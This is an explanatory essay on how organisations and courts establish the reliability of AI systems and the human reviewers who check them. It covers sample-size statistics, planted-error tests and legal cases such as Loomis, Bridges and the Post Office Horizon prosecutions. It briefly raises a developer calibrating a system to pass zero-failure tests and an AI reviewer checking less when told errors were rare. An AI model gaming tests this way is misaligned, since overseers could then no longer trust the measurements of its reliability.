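Suppose an organisation wants to show that its system makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. It tests the system on cases with known answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 2,995 cases. After 2,995 cases without an error, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass the same test less than 5% of the time.

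For a limit of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives 299 cases. Dividing three by the error rate approximates this number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By that rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free cases.

Kaur stresses that the test cases must be roughly independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Three thousand near-copies of one claim are not much better as a test than one claim. The organisation should also keep the cases from the developer, because a developer could calibrate the system to pass this kind of test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers.

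Even a system that meets the limit can easily make an error during the test. A system that is wrong on average once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, would get through 2,995 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. If the organisation decides in advance to allow one error, it needs to test about 4,740 cases.

### Testing the reviewer as well

Some reviewers can only stop an output, such as a person who approves or blocks each command before an AI agent runs it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls this *trivial monitoring*, because the person can halt the process but can't otherwise change its result. Blocking a harmless command wastes time but doesn't cause the harm the organisation is counting, so the second part of the formula drops out, leaving e = p(1 − c).

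The organisation can then reach its limit of 1 in 1,000 in two parts. If the agent proposes a harmful command less than 1 time in 100, and the reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those commands, fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful commands get through. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the 5% risk of being misled by luck between the two tests, with 2.5% for each. If each test kept the full 5%, the chance that at least one of them misled the organisation could be almost 10%.
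2. Test the agent. If it were harmful exactly 1 time in 100, the chance of a clean run would fall below 2.5% at 368 cases.
3. Test the reviewer with planted harmful commands. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% would catch 36 in a row less than 2.5% of the time, so the organisation needs 36 planted commands, all caught.
4. Add the two. The total is 404 cases instead of 2,995.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, divided the confidence level in the same way for two image-recognition networks that check the same road scene. Their formula divides the testing equally between the networks. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, each would need 117 clean cases (234 in total) to show that it fails less than about 3.2% of the time. This assumes that the networks fail independently.

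Dividing the 5% between the two tests is cautious, and it protects an organisation that works out its error limits after seeing the results. If the organisation fixes both limits beforehand and makes its claim only when both tests are clean, it can use 5% for each. The claim can be false only if the agent or the reviewer exceeds its error limit, and whichever does has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. The two tests would then take 299 cases and 29 planted errors, or 328 in total.

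Few real reviewers would pass this test. A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful commands would catch 36 in a row only about 16% of the time. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so they would almost certainly have failed by the second command.

Reviewers who catch fewer errors save less testing. Suppose they catch 65 of 100 planted errors, which is enough to show that they catch more than half. The organisation must then show that the agent is harmful less than 1 time in 500, which takes 1,843 clean cases. With the 100 planted errors, the total is 1,943 cases, about a third fewer than testing the agent alone would require.

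The test also needs harmless commands. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that someone who rejects everything detects every error. Such a reviewer would catch all 36 planted commands but make the agent useless.

### When an override can do harm

Most of the reviewers who matter in law and medicine can replace an output with their own decision as well as stop it. A doctor can replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and a caseworker can refuse an honest claimant whom the fraud score had cleared. For these reviewers, h matters a great deal, because nearly all of a good system's outputs are right and a reviewer could replace any of them with a wrong decision.

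To keep the final error rate below 1 in 1,000, the organisation has to show that reviewers turn fewer than about 1 in 1,000 correct outputs into errors. That takes about 3,000 correct outputs with no harmful overrides, so using a reviewer no longer saves any testing. It takes even more cases in practice, because the errors that reviewers miss also count towards the limit. If missed errors and harmful overrides are each allowed half of the limit, h has to be below 1 in 2,000, which takes nearly 6,000 cases to show. At four minutes per file, even 3,000 files would take a caseworker 200 hours.

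Testing the AI and the reviewer together would be simpler. If 2,995 final decisions contain no errors, the organisation has the evidence it needs without knowing p, c or h. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar test for a system that helps people evaluate tenders. The AI and the human evaluators together were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, below a limit of 5% set in advance, with 95% confidence. However, this test measured consistency, and consistent evaluators can still be wrong.

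The result of a combined test applies only to the combination tested. If the organisation updates the system or hires less experienced staff, it can't tell from that result how much the error rate will change. Strigini and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate the separate rates, which allow the error rate to be recalculated when the mix of cases changes.

### Planted errors and shared blind spots

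The saving in the stop-only case depends on the planted errors resembling the system's real ones. A clean run of 368 cases contains no examples of the system's mistakes, so the tester has to guess what they look like. Collecting 36 real errors from a system that is wrong once in 100 cases would take about 3,600 cases, more than the direct test the organisation was trying to avoid.

A tester who guesses wrong about which errors the system makes can overestimate how many of them reviewers will catch. Suppose the tester plants clerical errors, such as a wage slip from the wrong month, and reviewers catch 95% of them. But only half of the system's real errors are clerical. The other half look plausible, and reviewers catch only 20% of those. The true catch rate is then 57.5%. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, 0.43% of outputs are still wrong after review, which is over four times the limit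 of 1 in 1,000.

Cases that are difficult for the system may also be difficult for the reviewer. The formula for residual error allows for this as long as c is the catch rate on the system's own errors. But if the person and the machine are measured separately, multiplying their failure rates is right only if their misses are unrelated. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the rates in an example where a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, so that both miss only 6%. When nobody has shown that the misses are unrelated, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, recommends a standard bound under which the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of the two failure rates. In this example, both could miss anywhere from zero to 20% of hazards.

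Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks are correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. When they gave the networks different training data, designs and starting points, the correlation was still about 0.6. By their formula, each network would then need about 2,200 clean cases instead of 117 to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. Testing the two networks separately would take more cases than testing the pair directly.

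People and AI may share fewer errors than two neural networks trained on similar images do. But an organisation can't assume this, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving that the errors are weakly enough correlated takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

Average accuracy understates the value of a machine that is good at what people find hard. In a numerical example from Strigini and colleagues, readers with a computer aid miss 18.9% of cancers. If the aid makes a tenth as many errors on the easy cases, which are 90% of the total, the figure falls only to 18.7%, because readers mostly catch those cancers without help. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%.

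The organisation also can't work out a catch rate from how well people perform without the machine. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found that a mammography aid reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others. One possible reason for the increase is that a reader who would have recalled a patient over a borderline feature becomes less cautious when the aid doesn't mark it. If reviewers will see the system's output when they work, they therefore have to see it during the test too.

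Some errors never reach a reviewer. A caseworker who sees only flagged claims will catch none of the fraud that the score missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits in which AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect. Seventeen jurisdictions reached the study's target when people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did when people also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases.

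### Catching errors that hardly ever happen

If a tester hides 36 errors among 400 files, about 1 file in 11 is wrong. That is far more than in real use, as is true of most of the published experiments, so the test may overstate the catch rate. Strigini and colleagues raised this concern about mammography trials, where cancers are far more common than in ordinary screening, which finds them in less than 1% of cases. To plant 36 errors at a realistic rate of 1 in 100, the tester would need 3,600 files, which again takes more work than the direct test.

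*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models why the catch rate might fall. The longer a person checks, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute helps less. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a 90% catch rate requires about 11.5 minutes per document, and someone who thinks errors are rare won't spend that long.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When told that the drafts' author made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true error rate, it let none through. This isn't direct evidence about people, but if they respond similarly, an organisation that improves its system can't keep using the old catch rate, because its reviewers will check less.

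One solution is to keep planting errors in everyday work at the same rate as in the test, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends periodically measuring what share of planted faults reviewers catch. It also treats a reviewer who never overrides a system with known errors as not reviewing. Srivastava would give an organisation credit for human oversight only after it had tested reviewers with planted errors at a realistic workload and also counted the times they intervened wrongly.

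## Have courts accepted a human check as an answer to an untested system?

Courts have differed on whether a human check is enough, mostly because the people bringing the cases relied on different legal duties. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consult risk scores at sentencing, largely because the judge still chose the sentence. In cases from Canada, England and Texas, people also made the final decisions, but the courts still asked what the organisation, or the person affected, could find out about the system. None of these courts had a measurement of how often the human check caught the system's errors.

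Several of the tools are questionnaires or statistical formulas that few people would now call AI. They raise the same question, because officials used scores whose accuracy was disputed or unknown for the people being scored.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Before his sentencing, the county probation department assessed him with two instruments. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is a survey of a person's criminal record, work, family, companions and attitudes, and it requires the officer who fills it in to make some subjective judgments. Malenchik scored 41 points, which put him in the high-risk group. A screening questionnaire called SASSI indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with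 two suspended.

In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the defendant argued that nobody had established the scientific reliability of two assessment tools used in his sentencing, the LSI-R and the SASSI. All five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the sentence. They cited published research that the tools predict reoffending, and accuracy figures of 85% to 98% across treatment settings from SASSI's own manual. They gave no error rate for the LSI-R. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Indiana, so the state did not have to prove that the tools were scientifically reliable, as it might have at a trial.

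The justices also stressed that the trial judge had ample other reasons for the sentence. Malenchik had a long record, had committed the offence while on probation and had a pattern of dishonesty. Under their ruling, a judge may use a score to help decide how someone serves a sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it. The judge may not use it to set the total length or treat it as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance. This rule can also work against defendants. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a case decided the same day in which a defendant wanted credit for a relatively low score.

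The ruling left it to defendants to expose any weakness in a score. They could present contrary evidence or challenge how the probation officer had used the tool, and the court trusted trial judges to give the score its proper weight. A defendant who suspected that the LSI-R overstated the risk for people like him would have needed research to show this, which he was unlikely to have.

Six years later, Wisconsin's highest court heard a case with less reassuring evidence. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's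 history and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

Loomis could correct the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, but he argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe kept secret how its program calculated it.

The studies described in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reached different conclusions about the program's accuracy. A 2012 study in New York found it satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the program predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same prison system concluded that the program was reliable. Its general scale had a value of 0.70, the conventional standard, but its scale for violent offences fell short of that. On the usual version of this measure, 0.70 means that a person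 who reoffends has a 70% chance of scoring higher than one who doesn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

The news organisation ProPublica had also analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Florida and reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population.

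The justices said they could not judge the science. They upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that no Wisconsin validation study exists and that some studies have raised concerns about race.

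The warnings identify problems but not how large they are. A judge who reads them still doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or ignore it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, but that figure doesn't show that staff would disagree in the right cases.

### A score that made no difference

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the score had not changed the sentence. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

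The court's reason for approving COMPAS is awkward because the court also wrote that the tool helps judges by giving them more complete information. The score can help only in cases where it changes the sentence. Those are also the cases where its errors can do harm, because the defendant's sentence then depends partly on a prediction that nobody had validated in Wisconsin.

Suppose a defendant's record would justify either probation or prison, and a high score leads the judge to choose prison. The court's limits forbid this, but the judge could still list independent factors that support prison. An appeal court would then have trouble telling from the explanation that the score had decided the sentence.

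In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit. A judge may *consider* COMPAS, weighing it with other factors, but may not *rely* on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction is about how much the score influenced the judge, and research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that people can accurately report how much a machine's answer influenced them. The trial judge in this case saw the score before sentencing and gave his assurance only after Loomis challenged its use. A more reliable check would be to give the same file to other judges with and without the score.

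Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required judges to evaluate a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also said the court itself knew little about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Under her proposal, trial judges, who have less time, would have had to make an assessment that the state's highest court said it could not make.

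The decision mattered well beyond Loomis's own case. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, described risk assessments as increasingly common in the reports judges read before sentencing.

### Unvalidated tools in Canadian prisons

Canada's prison service also used tools that nobody had validated for some of the people it assessed, and it lost in court. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner serving two life sentences, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

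Prison staff made the decisions and had other factors to weigh besides the scores. But the scores could still affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

Canadian law requires the Correctional Service of Canada to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers the results of psychological and risk-assessment tests. They thought the results ought to be accurate because the service valued the tests for being open to scientific validation. The service had known for years that the tests might be culturally biased, but it kept using them without checking, even though research was feasible.

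According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*, courts dismissed an earlier challenge by Ewert, relying on a review that the Correctional Service of Canada said it would carry out. The service never completed that research.

The two dissenting judges read the duty more narrowly. They thought the provision required the service to keep accurate records of a prisoner's scores but not to find out whether the tests worked, so an accurately recorded score would satisfy it even if the test was useless.

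Ewert had to prove his claims under Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights, and he lost them because he could not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that using them had no rational connection to the government's purpose. The lack of research therefore helped his claim under the statute, which obliged the service to investigate, but hurt his Charter claims. Hill and Wolfe, two lawyers who wrote about the judgment, also stress that the service's obligations came from the statute and not the Charter.

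The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not set a minimum accuracy for the tools. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local validation study had led only to a written warning.

### Police officers who checked every match

The clearest court ruling on whether it is enough for a person to check every output concerns facial recognition. South Wales Police used the technology at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people, and raised an alert when two images were similar enough. An officer then compared the images. If the officer did not think they matched, the police took no further action.

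Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, argued among other things that the police had breached the *public sector equality duty*. It requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. A lower court rejected his claim, partly because it saw the officer's review as an important failsafe.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges rejected the argument that an officer's check of facial recognition matches was enough. The police had a duty to gather information before and during the trial of the technology, and an officer's later check of a match could not supply it. People also make mistakes when they identify faces, which is why English judges warn juries about identification evidence. The judges added that the officers' check did not address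 Bridges's main complaint, that the police had never obtained information about possible bias in the software.

The figures for one deployment show that the failsafe was imperfect. On a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, the software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong. The judgment records that officers did not intervene in one of those two cases, which implies that they did in the other.

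A police officer reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, although many of the false alerts for women matched just two faces on the watchlists. He also found that 98.5% of the false alerts were for white people, and concluded that he had seen no racial or gender bias.

The judges explained that these figures could not rule out bias, because nobody knew the race or sex of everyone the cameras had scanned. Suppose the cameras scan 9,900 white people and 100 Black people, and wrongly flag 98 of the white people and 2 of the Black people. White people account for 98% of the false alerts, but each Black person is about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged (2% compared with about 1%). The police automatically deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, which protected privacy but made it impossible to compare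 error rates between groups.

The software's maker said it had trained the program on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. It refused to release details of the training data because it considered them commercially sensitive. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias, either directly or through independent verification.

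There was no evidence that this particular software was biased. The lower court had counted that in the police's favour, but the Court of Appeal said this put "the cart before the horse", since the equality duty exists so that public bodies do not overlook such information. The judges declared that the police had breached that duty, as well as privacy and data protection law on other grounds. They did not ban the technology or say how much bias would be too much.

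Testing later proved possible. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published a study of facial recognition software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The study found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but more false matches for Black people at lower settings. An officer checking one alert at a time could hardly have discovered this difference between settings.

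### Teachers who could not verify their scores

In Houston, Texas, the dispute was about whether teachers could check their own scores. The school district bought the scores from the software company SAS, whose program estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used the scores to help decide whose contracts to end. It also had people observe lessons and rate teachers, and officials made the final employment decisions.

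SAS kept its formulas and source code secret, and the district did not audit the scores. An expert for the teachers had limited access to the program and could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct an error in one person's data without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the teachers' case to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure, known as *procedural due process*, before the government takes away a protected job. The judge thought a jury could find the procedure unfair because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. But he dismissed a separate claim that the program was too inaccurate for the district to use. Against that kind of claim, the government needs only a rational basis for its policy, and even an imprecise program can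 meet that test.

The parties settled in October 2017, so no court finally decided whether the procedure was unfair. The district agreed not to end a teacher's employment based on such scores as long as the teacher could not verify them. A district could meet that condition by disclosing more about its method, even if the method measured teaching poorly.

### Duties about a decision and duties about a system

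The courts used different tests in these cases, and the fictional benefits office would fare differently under each. Suppose an honest claimant loses her benefits after getting a high fraud score, and the caseworker can cite a missing payslip as another reason.

A court that reasoned as in Wisconsin would review that one decision. The payslip would greatly help the office because it supports the refusal independently of the score. The claimant would struggle to show that the score had affected the outcome.

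Under the equality duty in *Bridges*, the court would ask what the office had done to find out whether its score was biased. The duty applies before the office adopts the score and for as long as the score is in use, so a caseworker's work on one file cannot satisfy it. But the duty concerns protected groups, so an office could have a good defence if it showed that its score was equally unreliable for men and women, and for every ethnic group.

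The Canadian duty goes further because it covers accuracy generally, but it comes from a statute about prisoners. A benefits claimant could use the same argument only if a similar law applied to her. The Houston reasoning would help her see and dispute how the office calculated her score, if the law protected her benefits as it protected the teachers' jobs.

The rulings depended on the arguments people made as well as the facts. Loomis objected that COMPAS took sex into account, but he brought no equal protection claim, so the court analysed the objection only under due process. None of the rulings set a maximum error rate for a system or required an organisation to measure how often its human reviewers caught errors.

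### An official's duty to ask

England has an older and more general duty to make reasonable inquiries, which might cover the reliability of an AI system. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when AI materially influences an official's decision, the official must make reasonable inquiries about whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as about the facts of the case. The argument matters most when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, because the UK's data protection safeguards for automated decisions do not apply in those cases.

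The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to help. The Secretary of State thought the council could not finish in time and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

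The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found the order unlawful. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

For the benefits office, the argument is that a caseworker can't sensibly weigh a high fraud score without knowing roughly how often such scores go to honest claimants. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* also examines the duty as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs.

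But the duty is hard to enforce. Under later judgments, it is mainly the public body that decides how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so showing that more inquiry would have been sensible isn't enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where important interests are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard can work for AI, because information about reliability becomes more central as an authority relies more heavily on a system.

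Huq's version requires less of judges, since they would not need to create a new standard. But if the required inquiry depends on how much the benefits office relies on its score, the office could argue for a lighter inquiry by saying that its caseworkers give the score little weight, much as the trial judge in Wisconsin did. An office that investigated, found a high error rate and rationally decided to continue using the score might still have met the duty to inquire.

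Judges may expect more when the consequences are severe. Kumar-Banerjee's *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (2026) discusses a 2025 High Court case that suggests a more demanding duty when the Home Secretary detains migrants who show signs of severe mental illness. Immigration cases could also test how courts treat AI. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how two AI tools affect the quality of decisions.

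### Insurers that promised a doctor's decision

In several American lawsuits about health insurance, plaintiffs dispute whether human review took place. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth used its predictions to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict only guides care planning, and that medical directors make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

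The complaint alleges that the program has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure may greatly overstate the error rate. Still, the reversals suggest that the original review approved many refusals that were later overturned on appeal.

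In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims that it had breached its contract and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the judge could examine whether it had kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care. The judge did not decide whether the program was accurate or whether the doctors' review was genuine. At the end of 2025 the parties were still exchanging evidence.

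Another case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, concerns a system that compared claims with a list of approved tests and treatments. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said the system was simple sorting technology that sped up payment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept that the plans let an algorithm decide instead.

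In both cases the insurer's defence is that a doctor decides, which is also the promise the patients say it broke. As in the SCHUFA case, much depends on how closely people follow the machine. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If the patients prove that doctors simply approved such results, they could win without showing how often the program was wrong. But if the doctors did examine each case, the insurer kept its promise, and these contract claims would not require it to measure the program's errors.

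## Who has to prove that an AI system was reliable?

Who has to prove reliability depends largely on when the question comes up. Before a system goes into use, the provider must show that it works if there is a licensing regime. After the system has harmed someone, the injured person must prove in ordinary litigation that it failed, usually using records held by the provider or deployer. Lawmakers in England, the United States and the European Union have all considered shifting some of that burden, with mixed results.

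### Proof before use and proof after harm

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that looks for tumours on scans. Under premarket review, the company has to show a regulator how the program performs on the patients it is meant for. The company ran the tests, so it has the results. If the results are too weak, it can't sell the program, and patients don't have to prove that the program is unreliable.

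Without such a review, the question may come up only after the program misses a patient's tumour. In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. Each has to be more likely than not. She has her own scan and medical notes, but the company has the test results and the hospital has the records of how its staff used the program. If she can't get that evidence or pay an expert to interpret it, she will probably lose, even if the program is unreliable.

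Even the full test results might not be enough for a patient to win a lawsuit over a missed tumour. Suppose a good program would miss 3 of every 100 tumours and the one used on her misses 5. Two of every five misses are then due to the program's poor quality, but perhaps nobody can tell which two. The chance that hers is one of them is 40%, so she can't show that a better program would probably have found her tumour. Every other patient whose tumour the program missed could lose for the same reason. A regulator has to judge the program rather than explain one patient's result, so it can compare 5% with 3%.

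Litigation doesn't delay useful products, and it lets courts examine a system as people really use it. But it works only if people discover that a system harmed them and pursue a claim. In the UnitedHealth case, the families alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed a refusal of coverage.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal law makes it harder still to challenge a computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a presumption that judges developed: courts assume that a computer worked properly until someone produces evidence that it did not. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. (EWI is the Expert Witness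 Institute.)

The law used to require a party that relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. The rule was also easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, although the detective was not a computer expert.

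The Post Office prosecutions showed the harm the presumption could cause. Sub-postmasters ran local branches and kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money, demanded repayment, and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. But faults in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 900.

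A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that the system worked. But she could see only her own branch's transactions, while Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and a log of known errors. Without those records, she could not produce the evidence, so the burden of proof stayed on her.

These convictions had other causes besides the presumption. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for not investigating Horizon properly and not disclosing what it knew about the system's problems. The judges said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating the shortfalls Horizon reported as real losses. Many sub-postmasters had also pleaded guilty, some of them to avoid prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. A stricter rule would mainly have helped those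 who went to trial, though it might also have made the Post Office more reluctant to prosecute.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence, Computer Weekly reported. According to EWI, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. This exclusion would spare prosecutors from proving that every camera worked.

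The consultation closed in April 2025. The presumption was still in force later that year, when *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, called for urgent reform. The article pointed out that the courts service itself had covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. In 2026 the government's website still listed the consultation as a closed call for evidence, the label it uses before publishing an outcome.

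The presumption suits AI even less well than it suited Horizon. An accounting system that reports a false shortfall has malfunctioned, but a face-matching program can run exactly as its developer designed it and still pick out the wrong person in 2 of every 100 searches. Proof that it was "operating correctly" would not show whether it was right about a particular defendant. In its response to the government, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls for developers and prosecutors to prove that a system is reliable. It also asks prosecutors to acknowledge that a probabilistic system's errors can be important evidence for the defence.

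### Debts that stood unless people disproved them

The Australian government moved the burden of proof onto the public without going to court. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, not AI, to search for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

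Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average was often wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months, then stops work and claims benefits for the next six. Her average income over the year is A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the average makes it look as though she hid A$6,500.

The department asked people like her to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or could no longer find payslips from several years earlier, the department used the average and demanded repayment. It had the power to ask employers for payroll records, and its staff had often done so before Robodebt began, but under the scheme it left recipients to find the evidence.

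The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australian law had never required recipients to disprove a debt. In November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

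Some recipients had won their cases much earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the rulings. The department corrected those debts and continued to use the method.

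More human review would not necessarily have prevented this. In the scheme's first year, before the department moved the process online, its staff handled the cases and still used averages. A caseworker could help by phoning an employer, but checking the arithmetic behind the averages would not help. The Royal Commission recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms it uses to automate decisions available for independent experts to examine. It also wanted a public body to have the power to monitor and audit such systems.

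### Can a witness get machine output past the test?

In US federal courts, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. This requirement, in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, also applies when the expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules.

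The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

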